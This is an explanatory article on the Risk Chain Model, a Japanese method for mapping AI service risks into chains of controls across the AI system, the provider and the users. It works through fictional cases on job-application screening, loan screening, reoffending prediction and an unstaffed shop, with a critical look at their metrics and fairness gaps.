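# The Risk Chain Model (RCModel) for mapping the risks of AI services

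## What the Risk Chain Model is and why it was made

The Risk Chain Model (RCModel) is a method for working out how an AI service can fail and who can do something about it. Takashi Matsumoto and Arisa Ema published it in Japan in 2020 in *RCModel, a Risk Chain Model for Risk Reduction in AI Services*. They use "AI service" to mean any service that relies on the judgement of an AI model, including products such as smart speakers. A team that applies the method starts from a risk scenario, a concrete event that would keep the service from achieving its purpose. The team then draws a risk chain, a line through the weak points in the AI system, in the organisation that provides the service and among its users, in the order in which the risk would appear. The team places risk controls along that line. Each control is a measure, technical or not, that reduces the risk at one point.

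Matsumoto, the first author, worked at the audit firm Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu LLC and also had a post at the University of Tokyo. Ema is a researcher at the same university and at the research institute RIKEN. Her field, science and technology studies, examines how technology and society affect each other. She led the two projects behind the model, one funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency and the other by the Toyota Foundation.

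The earliest version, Matsumoto and Ema's *AI サービスのリスク低減を検討するリスクチェーンモデルの提案* (2020), is in Japanese and dated 4 June 2020. It presents the model as a policy recommendation, developed from a paper for the annual conference of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence on 12 June. The English version followed on 6 July. In June 2021 the university's Institute for Future Initiatives published Guide Ver 1.0, a short manual in Japanese and English; the English text is titled *Risk Chain Model (RCModel) Guide* (2021). Its five-step procedure begins with the values and objectives of the service, meaning what the service should achieve both for the business and as a social responsibility. The university and Deloitte Tohmatsu Risk Services also run a joint study group, which has published eleven fictional cases.

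### The gap between principles and practice

By 2020 governments and other bodies had written many AI principles. Matsumoto and Ema collected ten such documents from 2018 to 2020, including texts from Japan, the European Union, Singapore, China and the OECD, and found that the same word could cover different things. For example, "transparency" in Japan's AI Utilization Guidelines of August 2019 includes traceability (whether someone can check a decision afterwards) and explainability (whether someone can give the reasons for it). The European Commission's ethics guidelines add communication, while Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework treats explainability and transparency as separate matters. A company trying to make its service transparent would have different tasks under each text, and Matsumoto and Ema conclude that it can hardly tell which one to follow.

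Some of the practical aids are also very long, such as the European Commission's pilot assessment list, which had 129 items. The risks that matter vary from one service to the next. In the examples in Guide Ver 1.0, fairness is central for an AI that screens job or loan applicants, while an AI that inspects infrastructure from photographs has to cope with noisy images and changing conditions. Matsumoto and Ema argue that a provider who works through general principles as a checklist may lose sight of the few important risks, and that the running costs may cancel out the benefit of using the AI. They word this cautiously and cite no study in which it happened.

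Even a provider that has found its main risk may look for the remedy in the wrong place. Unfair decisions can come from biased training data, from the algorithm, or from the bias of the person who acts on the output. A model that predicted well at launch can get worse because the world has changed or users misuse it. As an example of misuse, Matsumoto and Ema cite the Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist messages in 2016 after users had fed it discriminatory remarks. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *A Risk-based Approach to AI Services* (2022) reports that Matsumoto, at a public event in July 2021, doubted that inspecting the model alone could resolve the risks, since harm can also start in the training data or in later changes to the data format and to how people apply the AI.

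At a December 2022 webinar, documented in the Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー Risk Chain Model to Practice* (2022), Matsumoto remarked that developers had built many tools for running models in production and explaining their outputs, but that people in the workplace often could not tell why or how to use them. A risk chain gives such a tool a purpose by tying it to one point in one scenario.

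The last part of the problem is organisational and the most specific to Japan. A company such as Google or Facebook gathers the data, develops the model and delivers the service itself, so it can deal with a risk wherever that is easiest. Matsumoto and Ema write that in Japan the data provider, model developer, operator of the computing environment and service provider are often different firms, though they give no figures. When these firms are separate, no single one can address every cause of a failure, and the service provider needs a common basis for talking to the others. Matsumoto and Ema intended the RCModel mainly for this purpose.

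### Swiss cheese, layered defence and J-SOX

Since no single measure is likely to be enough, Matsumoto and Ema looked to fields where people already combine several imperfect ones. In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, developed by the psychologist James Reason, each safeguard is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. Harm gets through only when the holes in all the slices line up. Computer security specialists apply the same idea, which they call layered defence, so that an attacker who gets past one barrier should meet another. The US National Security Agency's 2010 strategy divides countermeasures into people, technology and operations. The three layers of the Risk Chain Model closely resemble this division, with the AI system corresponding to technology, the provider to operations, and users to people.

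The most detailed precedent comes from auditing. Japan's internal control reporting system, known as J-SOX after the American Sarbanes-Oxley Act, requires companies to examine the processes behind their financial reports, to consider what could go wrong in each, and to put controls there. Matsumoto and Ema take the scenario in which someone books a fictitious sale. Four checks stand in the way:

1. When the order comes in, staff check the customer's credit.
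2. At delivery, they confirm that the transaction really exists.
3. When they record the sale and send the bill, they confirm that the customer has inspected and accepted the goods.
4. When payment falls due, they check the balance that the customer still owes.

A forged document might defeat any one of these checks, but to keep the fraud going, the forger has to invent a creditworthy customer, a delivery, an acceptance and finally a payment. Matsumoto and Ema apply this stepwise reduction of risk to AI services. The analogy is imperfect because one company can order its own staff to carry out all four accounting checks, whereas the provider of an AI service may have to persuade a supplier to keep better records or a customer to read a warning.

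### Layers, components and factors

Matsumoto and Ema sorted the keywords from the ten guidelines by whether the cause of a risk lies in the technology, in the provider's operations or with the user. The result has three levels, called layers, components and factors. The three layers are the AI system, the service provider and the user. Each layer has several components, such as "data" or "communication", and each component is a group of factors. A factor is a single entry, such as data balance or proper use, where a risk can arise or where someone can reduce it. The table lists the 38 factors in Guide Ver 1.0, grouped into ten components.

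| Layer | Component | Factors |
|---|---|---|
| AI system (13 factors) | AI model | accuracy, generalization, robustness, interpretability |
| | Data | data quality, data balance |
| | Application | process integrity, connectivity |
| | System environment | capability, stability, confidentiality, availability, traceability |
| Service provider (15 factors) | Code of conduct | accountability, dignity, fairness, privacy, transparency |
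| | Operation | scalability, sustainability, agility, safety, accessibility, auditability |
| | Communication | consensus, usability, understandability, correspondence |
| User (10 factors) | Understanding | user responsibility, human autonomy, expectation, effectiveness |
| | Usage environment | user ability, awareness, controllability, limitation |
| | Action | proper use, self-defence |

Several of the English names are misleading, and the Japanese original, the Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデル（RCModel）ガイド* (2021), makes their meaning clearer. In the original, "accessibility" means managing who may use the system and for what. "Effectiveness" is the user's understanding of how the service affects them. "Correspondence" is cooperation with the people involved, such as remote support for users or a way to contact outside experts. "Limitation" covers technical or legal restrictions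 that stop users from abusing the service. The diagram in the English guide also lists "user responsibility" twice; the second, under the usage environment, should read "user ability".

Sorting by layer can split one principle into two factors, as Matsumoto and Ema discuss in the case of explainability. For a person to understand why an AI reached a decision, the model must first produce some basis for it, such as a measure of how much each input feature counted. They call this interpretability and place it in the AI system, where developers can work on it. Someone must then turn that output into words or pictures that the user can follow. This is understandability, and it belongs to the service provider. Matsumoto and Ema cite the Japan Medical Association's worry that doctors may be unable to interpret the judgement of a "black box" correctly and explain it to patients. Settling that worry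 would require both a model that produces a basis for its judgements and a service that presents that basis clearly.

Other pairs work the same way. Traceability, in the system layer, means that the system records what it did and on what basis. Auditability, in the provider layer, means that someone, possibly a third party, monitors the system and investigates when trouble occurs. The Japanese terms for "capability" and "scalability" mean the scalability of the system and the scalability of the service. The first requires a computing environment that can run several models, and the second requires enough staff and support in the necessary languages. Splitting each pair shows which of two parties must act, which is unclear when a list of principles uses a single word such as "explainability".

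The set of factors has changed little since 2020. The appendix to the Japanese proposal lists 37, and the English version, published a month later, added "limitation" as a 38th. Matsumoto and Ema expected social incidents and new technology to change the factors and their places in the layers. Ver 1.0 came out before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### From scenario to control

During a training course in 2022, two employees of the air-conditioner manufacturer Daikin worked out a small case that shows how the terms fit together. The Institute for Future Initiatives reports it as a purely hypothetical service in which an AI predicts which air conditioners will break down, so that a company can plan its maintenance. The values and objectives are satisfied customers, less waste from repeat deliveries and surplus stock, and the company's social responsibility. In one risk scenario,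 abnormal weather sharply raises the temperature in one locality, the AI's judgement becomes biased towards that area, and too many of the maintenance staff go there.

The two employees put better prediction in the system layer, together with a record of the basis for each judgement. They also gave controls to the provider and the users. The provider compares the situation with past abnormal cases and shows why the AI recommends placing staff in a certain location. The maintenance team, who are the users, have a procedure for AI errors and make the decision themselves. If the model fails because its data includes no such heatwave, the comparison with past cases may still reveal the problem, and if that fails too, the team may notice that something is odd.

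A risk chain connects the factors in a scenario like this one. It can begin outside the AI system, and it may branch or run in both directions, since a user's mistake can also spoil the data the model learns from. Not every factor on the chain needs a control. Matsumoto and Ema point out that a provider may struggle to get data on a particular community, the model may be too complex, or users may lack the skill to judge its output. They advise the provider to prioritize controls that substantially reduce the risk, are easy to manage and are worth their cost. Two firms could therefore draw the same chain and reasonably put their controls in different places.

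The method is qualitative. A team judges how severe and how likely each scenario is when ranking them, but it does not assign probabilities to the factors along a chain or calculate the risk that remains once the controls are in place. This matters because the strength of layered checks depends on whether they fail independently. If four checks each miss one bad case in five and their misses are independent, one bad case in 625 gets past all four, compared with one in five if they all miss the same cases. Checks on AI can easily fail together, for example when a reviewer relies on an explanation from the model under review. The drawn chain looks the same whether or not the controls are independent, so the team has to assess this itself.

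## The method step by step: an AI that screens job applications

Matsumoto and Ema tried out their method on a made-up firm, Company A, which uses an AI to screen job applications. In their 2020 paper, they worked through one risk, unfair predictions. The study group then expanded the example into Case 01, the sample case in Guide Ver 1.0. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022) contains the full English version, with eleven risk chains.

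Company A has group companies around the world. New graduates and mid-career applicants submit an entry sheet, the application form that Japanese employers use. A recruiter loads the file in a browser, and the model gives a pass or fail recommendation and highlights the keywords that most affected it. The recruiter considers the recommendation, decides, gets the department head's approval and informs the applicant. Applicants who pass go on to an interview.

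The AI development department trained the model on past entry sheets. According to the Institute for Future Initiatives' Japanese guide, the label on each sheet records whether the company offered that person a job. New results are added to the training data as recruiters enter them, and the model is retrained every day. The new version goes live automatically if it gets at least 70% of cases right in cross-validation, a test on applications held back from training.

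The company's performance target is also 70%, but this figure is for precision, meaning that 70% of the applicants who pass the document screening should receive an offer after their interview.

### Values, scenarios and priorities

Step 1 in the guide is to define the values and objectives. Company A has four: to maintain and improve the level of hiring, to cut recruitment costs, to serve the whole group, and to recruit fairly as part of its social responsibility. The Institute for Future Initiatives warns in the guide that values can conflict, and advises the team to decide which comes first when they do. Case 01 does not rank Company A's values, although cost and fairness could easily conflict, since every extra human check takes staff time.

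In step 2 the team looks for risk scenarios that threaten these aims. Matsumoto and Ema recommend that a group with technical, legal and sales staff do this, consulting published guidelines and past incidents. They found seven scenarios in 2020, while Case 01 has sixteen, and most of the new ones concern how well the service works as a business tool.

| Objective | Scenarios with a risk chain | Scenarios without one |
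|---|---|---|
| Level of hiring | R001 poor assessment across job types; R002 falling performance; R003 small differences such as punctuation change the result; R004 false applications pass; R005 recruiters rely too much on the AI; R006 recruiters enter wrong results; R007 the company starts to seek different people; R008 new occupations | |
| Cost | | R009 running costs exceed the budget |
| Service for the group | R010 differences between group companies | R011 improvements come too slowly |
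| Social responsibility | R012 staff find and sell phrases that secure a pass; R013 unfair predictions for a group | R014 use of results for other purposes; R015 leaked predictions damage a reputation; R016 leaked personal data |

In 2020 Matsumoto and Ema ranked their seven scenarios by impact and likelihood. Unfair predictions came first and a leak of personal data last. They published the order but not the scores behind it.

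Guide Ver 1.0 keeps the idea of ranking scenarios by their effect on the values and objectives, in discussion with the people involved. Case 01 adds marks in three columns: technical difficulty ("uncertainty" in the full English version), environmental change, and risk caused by users. The heading in the Japanese guide calls this an evaluation of the risk's complexity, which is different from its size. All seven scenarios with two marks have a chain, as do four of the seven with one mark. The two with no marks have none. The three one-mark scenarios without a chain concern misused or leaked data, so the study group may have thought ordinary data protection and staff training would deal with them. The group gives no rule, however, and another team could not work out from the marks alone which chains to draw.

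### The 2020 chain for unfair predictions

In steps 3 and 4, the team draws a chain for each important scenario and looks for controls along it. Matsumoto and Ema chose the scenario in which the model makes inappropriate predictions for people of a particular country, region, race, gender or age. They sorted the causes into three stages. Failures of prevention let the unfairness arise, failures of detection keep people from noticing it, and failures of response leave it uncorrected.

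| Stage | Factor | What goes wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Data balance | The training data are biased | Adjust the proportions in the data, such as men to women |
| | Generalization | The algorithm is biased | Remove inputs such as gender and nationality |
| Detection | Interpretability | Nobody knows the basis for a judgement | Make the model output its basis, such as the weight of each input |
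| | Traceability | Nobody can check the judgements | Store a comparison of results by group during training, and the basis for each judgement in use |
| | Fairness | People apply different standards | List the points of concern and inform everyone involved |
| | Transparency | A tendency against some group stays hidden | Disclose any such tendency to the recruiters |
| | Consensus | Provider and recruiters have no shared understanding | Agree on the accuracy, the cautions and who is responsible for the final decision |
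| Response | Human autonomy | Recruiters rely too much on the AI | Take the cautions into account when deciding |
| | Expectation | Recruiters do not know of the tendency | Check the accuracy and the cautions |
| | Controllability | An unclear process lets discrimination stand | Settle who has the final say and whether to adopt the AI's judgement |
| | Proper use | The final selection is unfair | Check the decision for discrimination before making it final |

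The chain runs one way, from data balance to proper use, because it follows the information from the AI system through the provider to the user. In this version the AI development department is also the service provider, so it carries out the controls from data balance to consensus. The recruiters carry out the other four.

The links in the chain depend on one another. One example at an online event that the Institute for Future Initiatives held on this case in July 2021 was a Japanese firm whose model has too little data on foreign applicants to judge them properly. If the firm cannot get more data, prevention fails, but the firm can still tell its recruiters that the model is weak here, and they can judge those applications themselves. This works only if somebody has noticed the weakness, which is why five of the eleven factors concern detection.

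Matsumoto and Ema suggest a control for every factor, although a company need not adopt them all. Choosing which controls to adopt may be the hardest decision for a real provider, but Case 01 does not include that choice for Company A or give any costs.

### The 2021 chain for different types of job

In Case 01, the HR department of Company A is the service provider, the AI development department builds the system, and the users are recruiters in the group companies. The first scenario, R001, is that the company cannot properly assess the AI's contribution unless it sets a suitable target for each type of job. Suppose 60 sales applicants pass the screening and 48 receive offers, while 40 engineering applicants pass and 22 receive offers. Overall precision is 70%, but it is 80% for sales and only 55% for engineering.

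The chain has nine numbered controls:

1. Accountability (provider): the HR departments of Company A and the group companies set a target for each type of job.
2. Scalability (provider): Company A's HR department organizes enough staff to develop and run several models.
3. Capability (AI system): the IT department supplies a computing environment for them.
4. Data balance (AI system): the AI development department secures enough training data for each type of job.
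5. Accuracy (AI system): the same department develops a model that predicts well enough for each type.
6. Proper use (user): recruiters in the group companies enter the actual results.
7. Traceability (AI system): the IT department stores the usage logs.
8. Auditability (provider): the HR departments of Company A and the group companies check the performance of each model.
9. Sustainability (provider): Company A's HR department has the models retrained.

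This chain starts with the provider, moves to the AI system and the user, and returns through the AI system to the provider. The HR departments can check a model only if they have a target to compare it with, a log of its advice and the real outcomes, so a recruiter who does not enter results weakens their check. The AI development department is responsible for only two of the nine controls, so a review limited to the developers' work would miss most of this chain.

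Speakers at the July 2021 event saw difficulties in several of these controls. Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor at the institute, expected training data for each type of job to remain scarce for the foreseeable future, though he thought a company that started collecting it then would have enough in the long term. Yosuke Motohashi, a senior data analyst, found it hard to define good performance for a recruitment AI. Hiring has no measure as simple as whether customers buy a recommended product. Shizuka Shimizu, president of the company Funleash, speaking from the standpoint of corporate HR, regarded even a very good candidate who leaves within a year as a hiring failure. She wanted the AI to receive feedback from placement, evaluation and staff development as well. Under Company A's precision target, that candidate counts as a success because the target only covers outcomes up to the job offer.

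### Dividing up the work

Step 5 collects the controls from all the chains and sorts them by who must carry them out. Company A's HR department has the most duties, with 14, including retraining, disclosing the model's weaknesses and watching for abuse. The AI development department has eight. The IT department keeps the logs and protects the data, the legal department runs an internal reporting desk, and internal audit conducts audits. Top management approves the controls and decides what the company means by fairness. In the group companies, the HR departments and the individual recruiters have six duties each, and the recruiters' duties include making the final decision.

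The guide advises teams to do all this during a trial or in development, so that the necessary controls are in place before the service starts. They should then review the scenarios regularly, because changes in business or law can make different risks important.

### What 70% precision leaves out

Suppose 1,000 people apply to Company A, the model passes 100, the recruiters follow its advice, and 70 of the 100 receive an offer. Precision is 70%, so the company meets its target. The calculation leaves out the 900 people the model rejected. Precision is 70% whether 20 of them would have earned an offer at interview or 200.

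Calculating precision for each group does not solve the problem. Suppose half of the applicants are women and the model passes 90 men and 10 women. If 63 of the men and 7 of the women get offers, precision is 70% for both groups, although men were nine times as likely as women to get an interview.

The usual measure of what a model misses is recall, the share of all suitable applicants that it passes. The study group considered recall but gave it up for lack of data. The group defined recall differently, as the share of AI rejections that also ended without an offer, but that measure needs the same missing data. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024), a study of algorithms that screen résumés, faced the same difficulty, known as the "selective labels" problem. It had demographic data on all applicants but hiring and offer outcomes only for those who were interviewed.

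Company A could still compare the pass rates of men and women, which are 18% and 2% in the example. The gap does not prove unfairness, since the groups may differ in their qualifications, but it would give the company a reason to investigate. To estimate how many good applicants the model misses, the company could interview a random sample of the rejected applicants. Case 01 includes no such control.

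Some of the other controls help less than they appear to. Removing gender from the inputs leaves in everything that correlates with it, such as a degree from a women's university or a career break to raise children. Balancing the numbers of men and women does not correct the labels, so if past recruiters were reluctant to make offers to women, the model can learn the same bias from balanced data. Daily retraining may make matters worse, because each wrongly rejected applicant becomes a training example of a bad candidate. The automatic test before each release would not catch this. Only 70 of the 1,000 applications end in an offer, so a model that rejected everyone would be right 93% of the time and pass the 70% threshold.

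The human decision is the most obvious safeguard. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters who drew up shortlists, found evidence that it helps. On a scale where higher means fairer between men and women, the AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters chose from those recommendations, still slightly below the 0.813 of recruiters who searched without them. Company A's recruiters may well correct less than this. According to the Japanese guide, data on recall is lacking because the HR department later passes only a few of the applicants rejected at the document stage. The study group's example therefore assumes that people seldom reverse a rejection. Recruiters who have to cut costs also have little reason to reread 900 rejected applications.

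The most useful control against unfair rejection is comparing results by group, which Matsumoto and Ema placed under traceability in 2020. The fairness chain in Case 01 no longer includes this comparison. Instead, the HR department reviews the model's tendencies in light of the company's fairness policy. That review would reveal the gap in the example if the reviewers compared the groups' pass rates, but Case 01 does not specify that they should.

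A later government version of the case, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *主体横断的な仮想事例* (2024), applies Japan's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business to the same service. It goes further than the earlier version by having the system log every prediction and the provider continually monitor the logs for bias. Since the logs include the rejected applicants, this monitoring could reveal a difference in pass rates, but not how many of the 900 were good applicants.

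### Would another team draw the same chain?

The 2020 paper is not entirely consistent in naming the four user factors in its chain. The text lists human autonomy, expectation, controllability and proper use, but the table of causes has "consensus" in place of human autonomy, and the table of controls has "effectiveness" in place of expectation. The first mismatch is a translation error, but the second is already in the Japanese original. Matsumoto and Ema define expectation there as what users expect of the service and effectiveness as the risks connected with it. The control listed under "effectiveness", checking the accuracy and the cautions, fits both definitions.

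Filing one control under two different factors would do no harm at Company A, because the recruiters would do the same thing under either factor. But the two people who devised the factors made this slip, so separate teams will probably make it more often, and their chains would be hard to compare.

The later revisions changed controls as well as names. The 2021 fairness chain has eight controls instead of eleven, omitting interpretability, traceability and human autonomy, and the study group does not explain why. The Institute for Future Initiatives' *リスクチェーンモデルの応用事例ウェビナー* (2022) documents an October 2022 event where the case came up again. Researchers from the university and the technology company Fujitsu had analysed it using Fujitsu's AI ethics impact assessment, which derives risks from a diagram of the system and the people around it. They found seven of the sixteen scenarios this way,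 but had trouble identifying those involving deliberate abuse, damage to reputation, or changes in the business or among users.

It did, however, reveal two controls that the fairness chain lacked: checking whether the training labels are valid, which addresses the problem of biased past decisions, and regular monitoring by a third party. Matsumoto said that he and many experts had already discussed the recruitment case more than ten times. Shiroyama concluded that asking the people involved is necessary but not sufficient. A first chain by a single team is therefore likely to have gaps, and a second method seems a good way to find some of them.

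### The applicant

Matsumoto and Ema define users as the direct users of an AI service, which at Company A means the recruiters. The applicant has the most to lose from an unfair rejection but appears in the diagrams of Case 01 under "others" and as a "data provider", not as a user. The applicant is responsible for none of the controls.

The model's user layer includes a factor that would suit an applicant: self-defence, which includes making a claim after suffering a disadvantage. Case 01 uses it only once, in the chain for false applications, where the recruiter checks whether the applicant has lied. There it protects the company from the applicant. None of the chains includes a way for a rejected applicant to complain.

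Shimizu raised this gap at the July 2021 event. She wanted the company to tell candidates clearly how it would use their data, and she was concerned about their consent. She wanted anyone who felt disadvantaged to be able to file a claim and find out who was responsible. She also wanted the company to monitor whether candidates in particular categories were being disadvantaged. Shiroyama agreed that a recruitment AI needs to be accompanied by a way for people to give their views, partly because ideas of fairness change and differ between organizations.

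Motohashi argued that a company must define fairness before it can build fairness into an AI or check the results. He described two corrections. An algorithm can adjust the score of each applicant affected by gender bias, or the company can bring the final numbers of men and women across the whole pool close to equal. The choice can change which applicants get through, but Case 01 leaves the definition of fairness to top management.

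The ministry's version does more for applicants, although it also treats the recruiters as the users and states that the case has no "non-business users". The recruiters tell applicants that the company uses an AI and, where necessary, give information about the basis for its judgement. They explain who will receive the data and for what purpose, and ask for consent. The company also keeps a separate route for people who may have trouble preparing an electronic entry sheet, for example in programmes for hiring people with disabilities. The Risk Chain Model lets a team include the person being assessed in the chain. In the study group's loan case, the applicant is a user.

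## Four more cases: loans, reoffending, an unstaffed shop and plant operation

The University of Tokyo's AI Service and Risk Coordination Study Group published eleven cases between July 2021 and April 2022. It says that all of them are fictional and that they neither criticize nor vouch for any company or AI service. Besides the recruitment case and the four below, the cases cover power line inspection, defect detection, a road guide robot, cancer diagnosis, smart appliances and a driverless bus.

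| Case | Who uses the output | Target | Scenarios | Chains drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07 Loan screening | Applicants and bank loan officers | Bad debt of at most 2% among people who receive a loan | 12 | 8 |
| 06 Reoffending | Prosecutors, lay judges, police, probation officers | 75% of people rated high-risk go on to reoffend | 13 | 7 |
| 02 Unstaffed shop | Shoppers | 93.3% of customers served correctly | 15 | 9 |
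| 11 Plant operation | Plant operators | A score at least as good as that of veteran operators | 12 | 5 |

### Loan screening (Case 07)

Someone considering a loan from Bank A enters the desired amount in a web form and receives a score, an interest rate and a borrowing limit. If the person applies, a loan officer uses the AI's figures as a reference in working out a detailed offer, and may overrule them. In the Case 07 volume of the University of Tokyo's *Risk Assessment & Control Coordination for AI services* (2022), the bank trains the model on its own loan records, credit bureau data and social media data. It looks at an applicant's social media only with permission.

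The bank wants to sell more loans, keep its screening sound and efficient, and meet its social responsibility. The risk scenarios include losing good customers by refusing too many people, repeating the same bad loans because someone mislabelled the training data, false applications, officers who never question the AI, and unfair predictions by race or sex.

The 2% target covers only people who got a loan, so the bank could meet it by refusing nearly everyone. The study group deals with this better than it did in the recruitment case. One chain includes a regular check for excessive refusals. The loan department also gets a daily email listing applicants whose limit was lower than the amount they wanted, along with the features that most influenced the prediction. This shows officers which applications to review, but the bank still never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

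Another scenario is that the bank cannot give an applicant a reasonable explanation of the result. Its chain has 13 controls:

1. Accountability: the loan department defines how strict the AI's screening should be.
2. Fairness: the loan department considers what fairness requires.
3. Transparency: the IT services and loan departments identify the customers for whom the bank deliberately relaxes its screening, and those for whom they cannot rule out negative judgements.
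4. Usability: the same departments provide a form that prevents input errors.
5. User responsibility: the applicant understands that the application must be truthful.
6. Accuracy: the model development department trains the model to predict well enough.
7. Interpretability: it makes the model output the basis for each judgement.
8. Process integrity: it has the system refer unstable predictions to a human examiner.
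9. Traceability: the IT services department stores the history of judgements.
10. Understandability: the IT services and loan departments display the result clearly.
11. Self-defence: an applicant who is not satisfied objects to the bank.
12. Auditability: the IT services and loan departments use the recorded basis to check whether the judgement was valid.
13. Safety: the loan department responds to the customer appropriately.

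The model's developers are responsible for only three of the 13 controls for this risk, though a plain list might reduce it to a single line about explainability, which sounds like their job. The chain starts with the bank's decisions about how strict to be and with whom, and an explanation based only on the model's output could easily omit that policy.

Control 11 depends on the applicant, whose objection to a low limit is useful only if it identifies a mistake. The bank shows the features behind a prediction to its officers and not to applicants, so an applicant would not find out that, for example, a credit bureau record was out of date. In the English text of control 10, the bank displays the "judgment basis", but in the Institute for Future Initiatives' Japanese original it displays only the result, which matches the description of the system.

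Applicants can partly get around this by adding information, such as their assets, having the AI predict again, and comparing the new result with earlier ones. This shows the effect of what they added, but not of the data that the bank got elsewhere. The bank could show applicants the features it already sends to its officers, but that would also help people who want to falsify an application. The study group does not weigh these two risks against each other.

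Under control 12, the bank currently has to find the mistake itself, which depends heavily on what its staff know that the model does not. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a financial technology company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more "soft information" (knowledge that is hard to put into figures), and less when their own interests diverged from the company's. The study group mentions little that Bank A's officers know and the model lacks, other than which customers the bank is courting.

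The IT services and loan departments, which together provide the service, have 16 duties, including the fairness policy, model checks and customer support. The model developers have six. The loan officers, as users, have seven, including giving the model accurate feedback and following a manual procedure during breakdowns. The applicants' three duties are giving truthful input, objecting, and "automatic control for illegal input". The last is listed under applicants by mistake, because it means blocking someone who, for example, links a fraudulent social media account, and only the bank can do that.

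### Predicting reoffending (Case 06)

In this case from the Institute for Future Initiatives, a court asks a defendant a fixed set of questions on topics such as work, education, local ties, drug use, beliefs and crimes in the family. An AI model combines the answers with the defendant's criminal record and scores the likelihood of reoffending on a ten-point scale. It also outputs the answers that most affected the score and similar past cases. Prosecutors and lay judges, who are citizens chosen for a single trial, use the score as one opinion when considering the sentence. Police also use it in investigations, and probation officers use it to supervise people on parole. Company C develops the model, and the administrative department of the Supreme Court provides the service.

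The objectives are reduced reoffending, proper use by each group of users, and social responsibility. The table of scenarios adds a fourth objective, a lighter workload. The scenarios include falling accuracy, scores that change with every retraining, unfairness by race or sex, use of the score for unintended purposes, and defendants who lie.

Even if the model meets its 75% target, 25 of every 100 people it rates high-risk would not have reoffended. The study group recognizes a safety risk, but describes it as more reoffending after wrong judgements. It also lists "wrong judgements" as a separate scenario, which could include a harmless person spending longer in prison, but no scenario names that harm. The closest is one in which the AI's ratings are too negative for everyone, and the damage listed there is an excessive burden on the officials.

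| Factor | Who acts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Company C | Output the basis for each score |
| Traceability | Company C | Record the scores and their basis |
| Understandability | Supreme Court administration | Present the basis clearly |
| Human autonomy | Users | Make the final decision |
| Self-defence | Users | Report predictions that seem too negative |
| Correspondence | Supreme Court administration | Take such reports up with the developers |
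| Auditability | Supreme Court administration | Examine how often the model overrates the risk |
| Accountability | Supreme Court administration | Reconsider the level at which it flags people |
| Sustainability | Supreme Court administration and Company C | Change the model |

The chain includes a path for correcting the model, which a plain list would not. It also shows how much depends on an official noticing that the scores are too high.

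A lay judge can hardly do this, because he or she sees only one defendant and one score and has nothing to compare them to. A probation officer sees many people and is better placed, but it may take years to learn whether someone reoffends, and a person who gets a longer sentence because of a high score cannot prove the score wrong from prison. The administration could eventually compare released people's scores with whether they reoffended. For sentencing, the main use of the service, users' reports come too late or not at all.

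"Self-defence" is also an odd name for this control, since the defendant may be the one who needs protection. The study group includes defendants in its chart of the parties but gives them no duties and no remedy, and it leaves out defence lawyers. The Supreme Court administration has 15 duties. The users have nine, including making the final decision, knowing how accurate the model is, and revising supervision plans when the model overrates the risk. Company C handles the model, the data and the records. The Chief Justice approves the controls and answers to the public.

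The chain for lying defendants is weaker. It has the same ten factors, in the same order, as the chain for wrongly labelled customers in the loan case, with nearly the same controls. Two of the controls, linking the system to outside records and checking the training data, might expose some false answers. But an interface that prevents slips and a reminder that wrong feedback harms the model are sensible measures against clerical errors and do nothing to stop a deliberate lie. A team can evidently complete the diagram without thinking through the scenario.

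### Could a team decide against the service?

The method gives a team some grounds for rejecting a service or one of its uses. Under Guide Ver 1.0, the necessary controls should be in place before launch, so a service should not start if one of them is impossible. In Case 06, a team concerned about the problem with lay judges could keep the score out of trials and consider it only for probation. Matsumoto and Ema also wanted the people involved to state how much risk they would tolerate, and suggested third-party evaluation in high-risk areas, including public institutions.

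However, none of the five steps ends in a decision on whether to go ahead. A team that finds adequate controls too expensive could even take the advice to weigh controls against their cost as a reason to adopt fewer and launch anyway.

A more basic obstacle is that every risk scenario takes the values and objectives of the service as given. Someone may object to the objective, for example because they believe nobody should get a longer sentence for a relative's crimes. A team could file that objection under social responsibility, but the next steps would have it look for controls on a practice that the objector wants to end. In Case 06, the Chief Justice considers the objectives and approves the controls, but the study group lists no separate decision on whether courts should use such a score.

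A team can therefore use the method to find reasons for rejecting a service, but the team has to raise the possibility of rejection on its own. The method could add a step in which someone independent of the provider compares the remaining risk with a limit set in advance. Independence would matter a great deal here, because the provider is the administration of the country's highest court and the main users work in the courts below it.

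Japan's Ministry of Justice commissioned a study of a related use, bringing AI into probation assessments. The company AiCAN delivered its final report, *令和4年度 保護観察におけるアセスメントへのAI導入に関する調査研究業務 最終結果報告書* (2022), in August 2022, a year after Case 06. The report covers risk prediction and gives AiCAN's views, not the ministry's.

### An unstaffed convenience store (Case 02)

The stakes are much lower in the unstaffed shop, another case from the Institute for Future Initiatives, but no employee is there to notice a wrong bill. Customers take what they want, an image recognition system works out the price, and the customers pay electronically on the way out. A screen lists the items, and the customer corrects any mistakes. Company J runs the chain of stores, and Company X supplies the trained model, sensors and screens.

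Company J wants to open around the clock, keep customers satisfied, earn more per store and serve thinly populated areas. Regional stores would always be unstaffed. Stores in greater Tokyo would be unstaffed only late at night, because they have too much other work during the day, such as handling parcels and bill payments. Possible problems include dim light, new packaging, a shopper who becomes unrecognizable after taking off a coat, abuse of the correction function, and sales of alcohol or tobacco to minors.

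The accuracy target comes from the capacity of the support staff. Company J expects 1,200 customers a day and can deal with problems for about 80 of them, so the system has to serve the other 1,120, or 93.3%, correctly. This is a sensible way to set a target, but it requires higher accuracy on individual items. If each customer buys five items and errors are independent, the AI must recognize about 98.6% of items to get 93.3% of the bills right. Customers who correct their own bills reduce the accuracy the AI needs.

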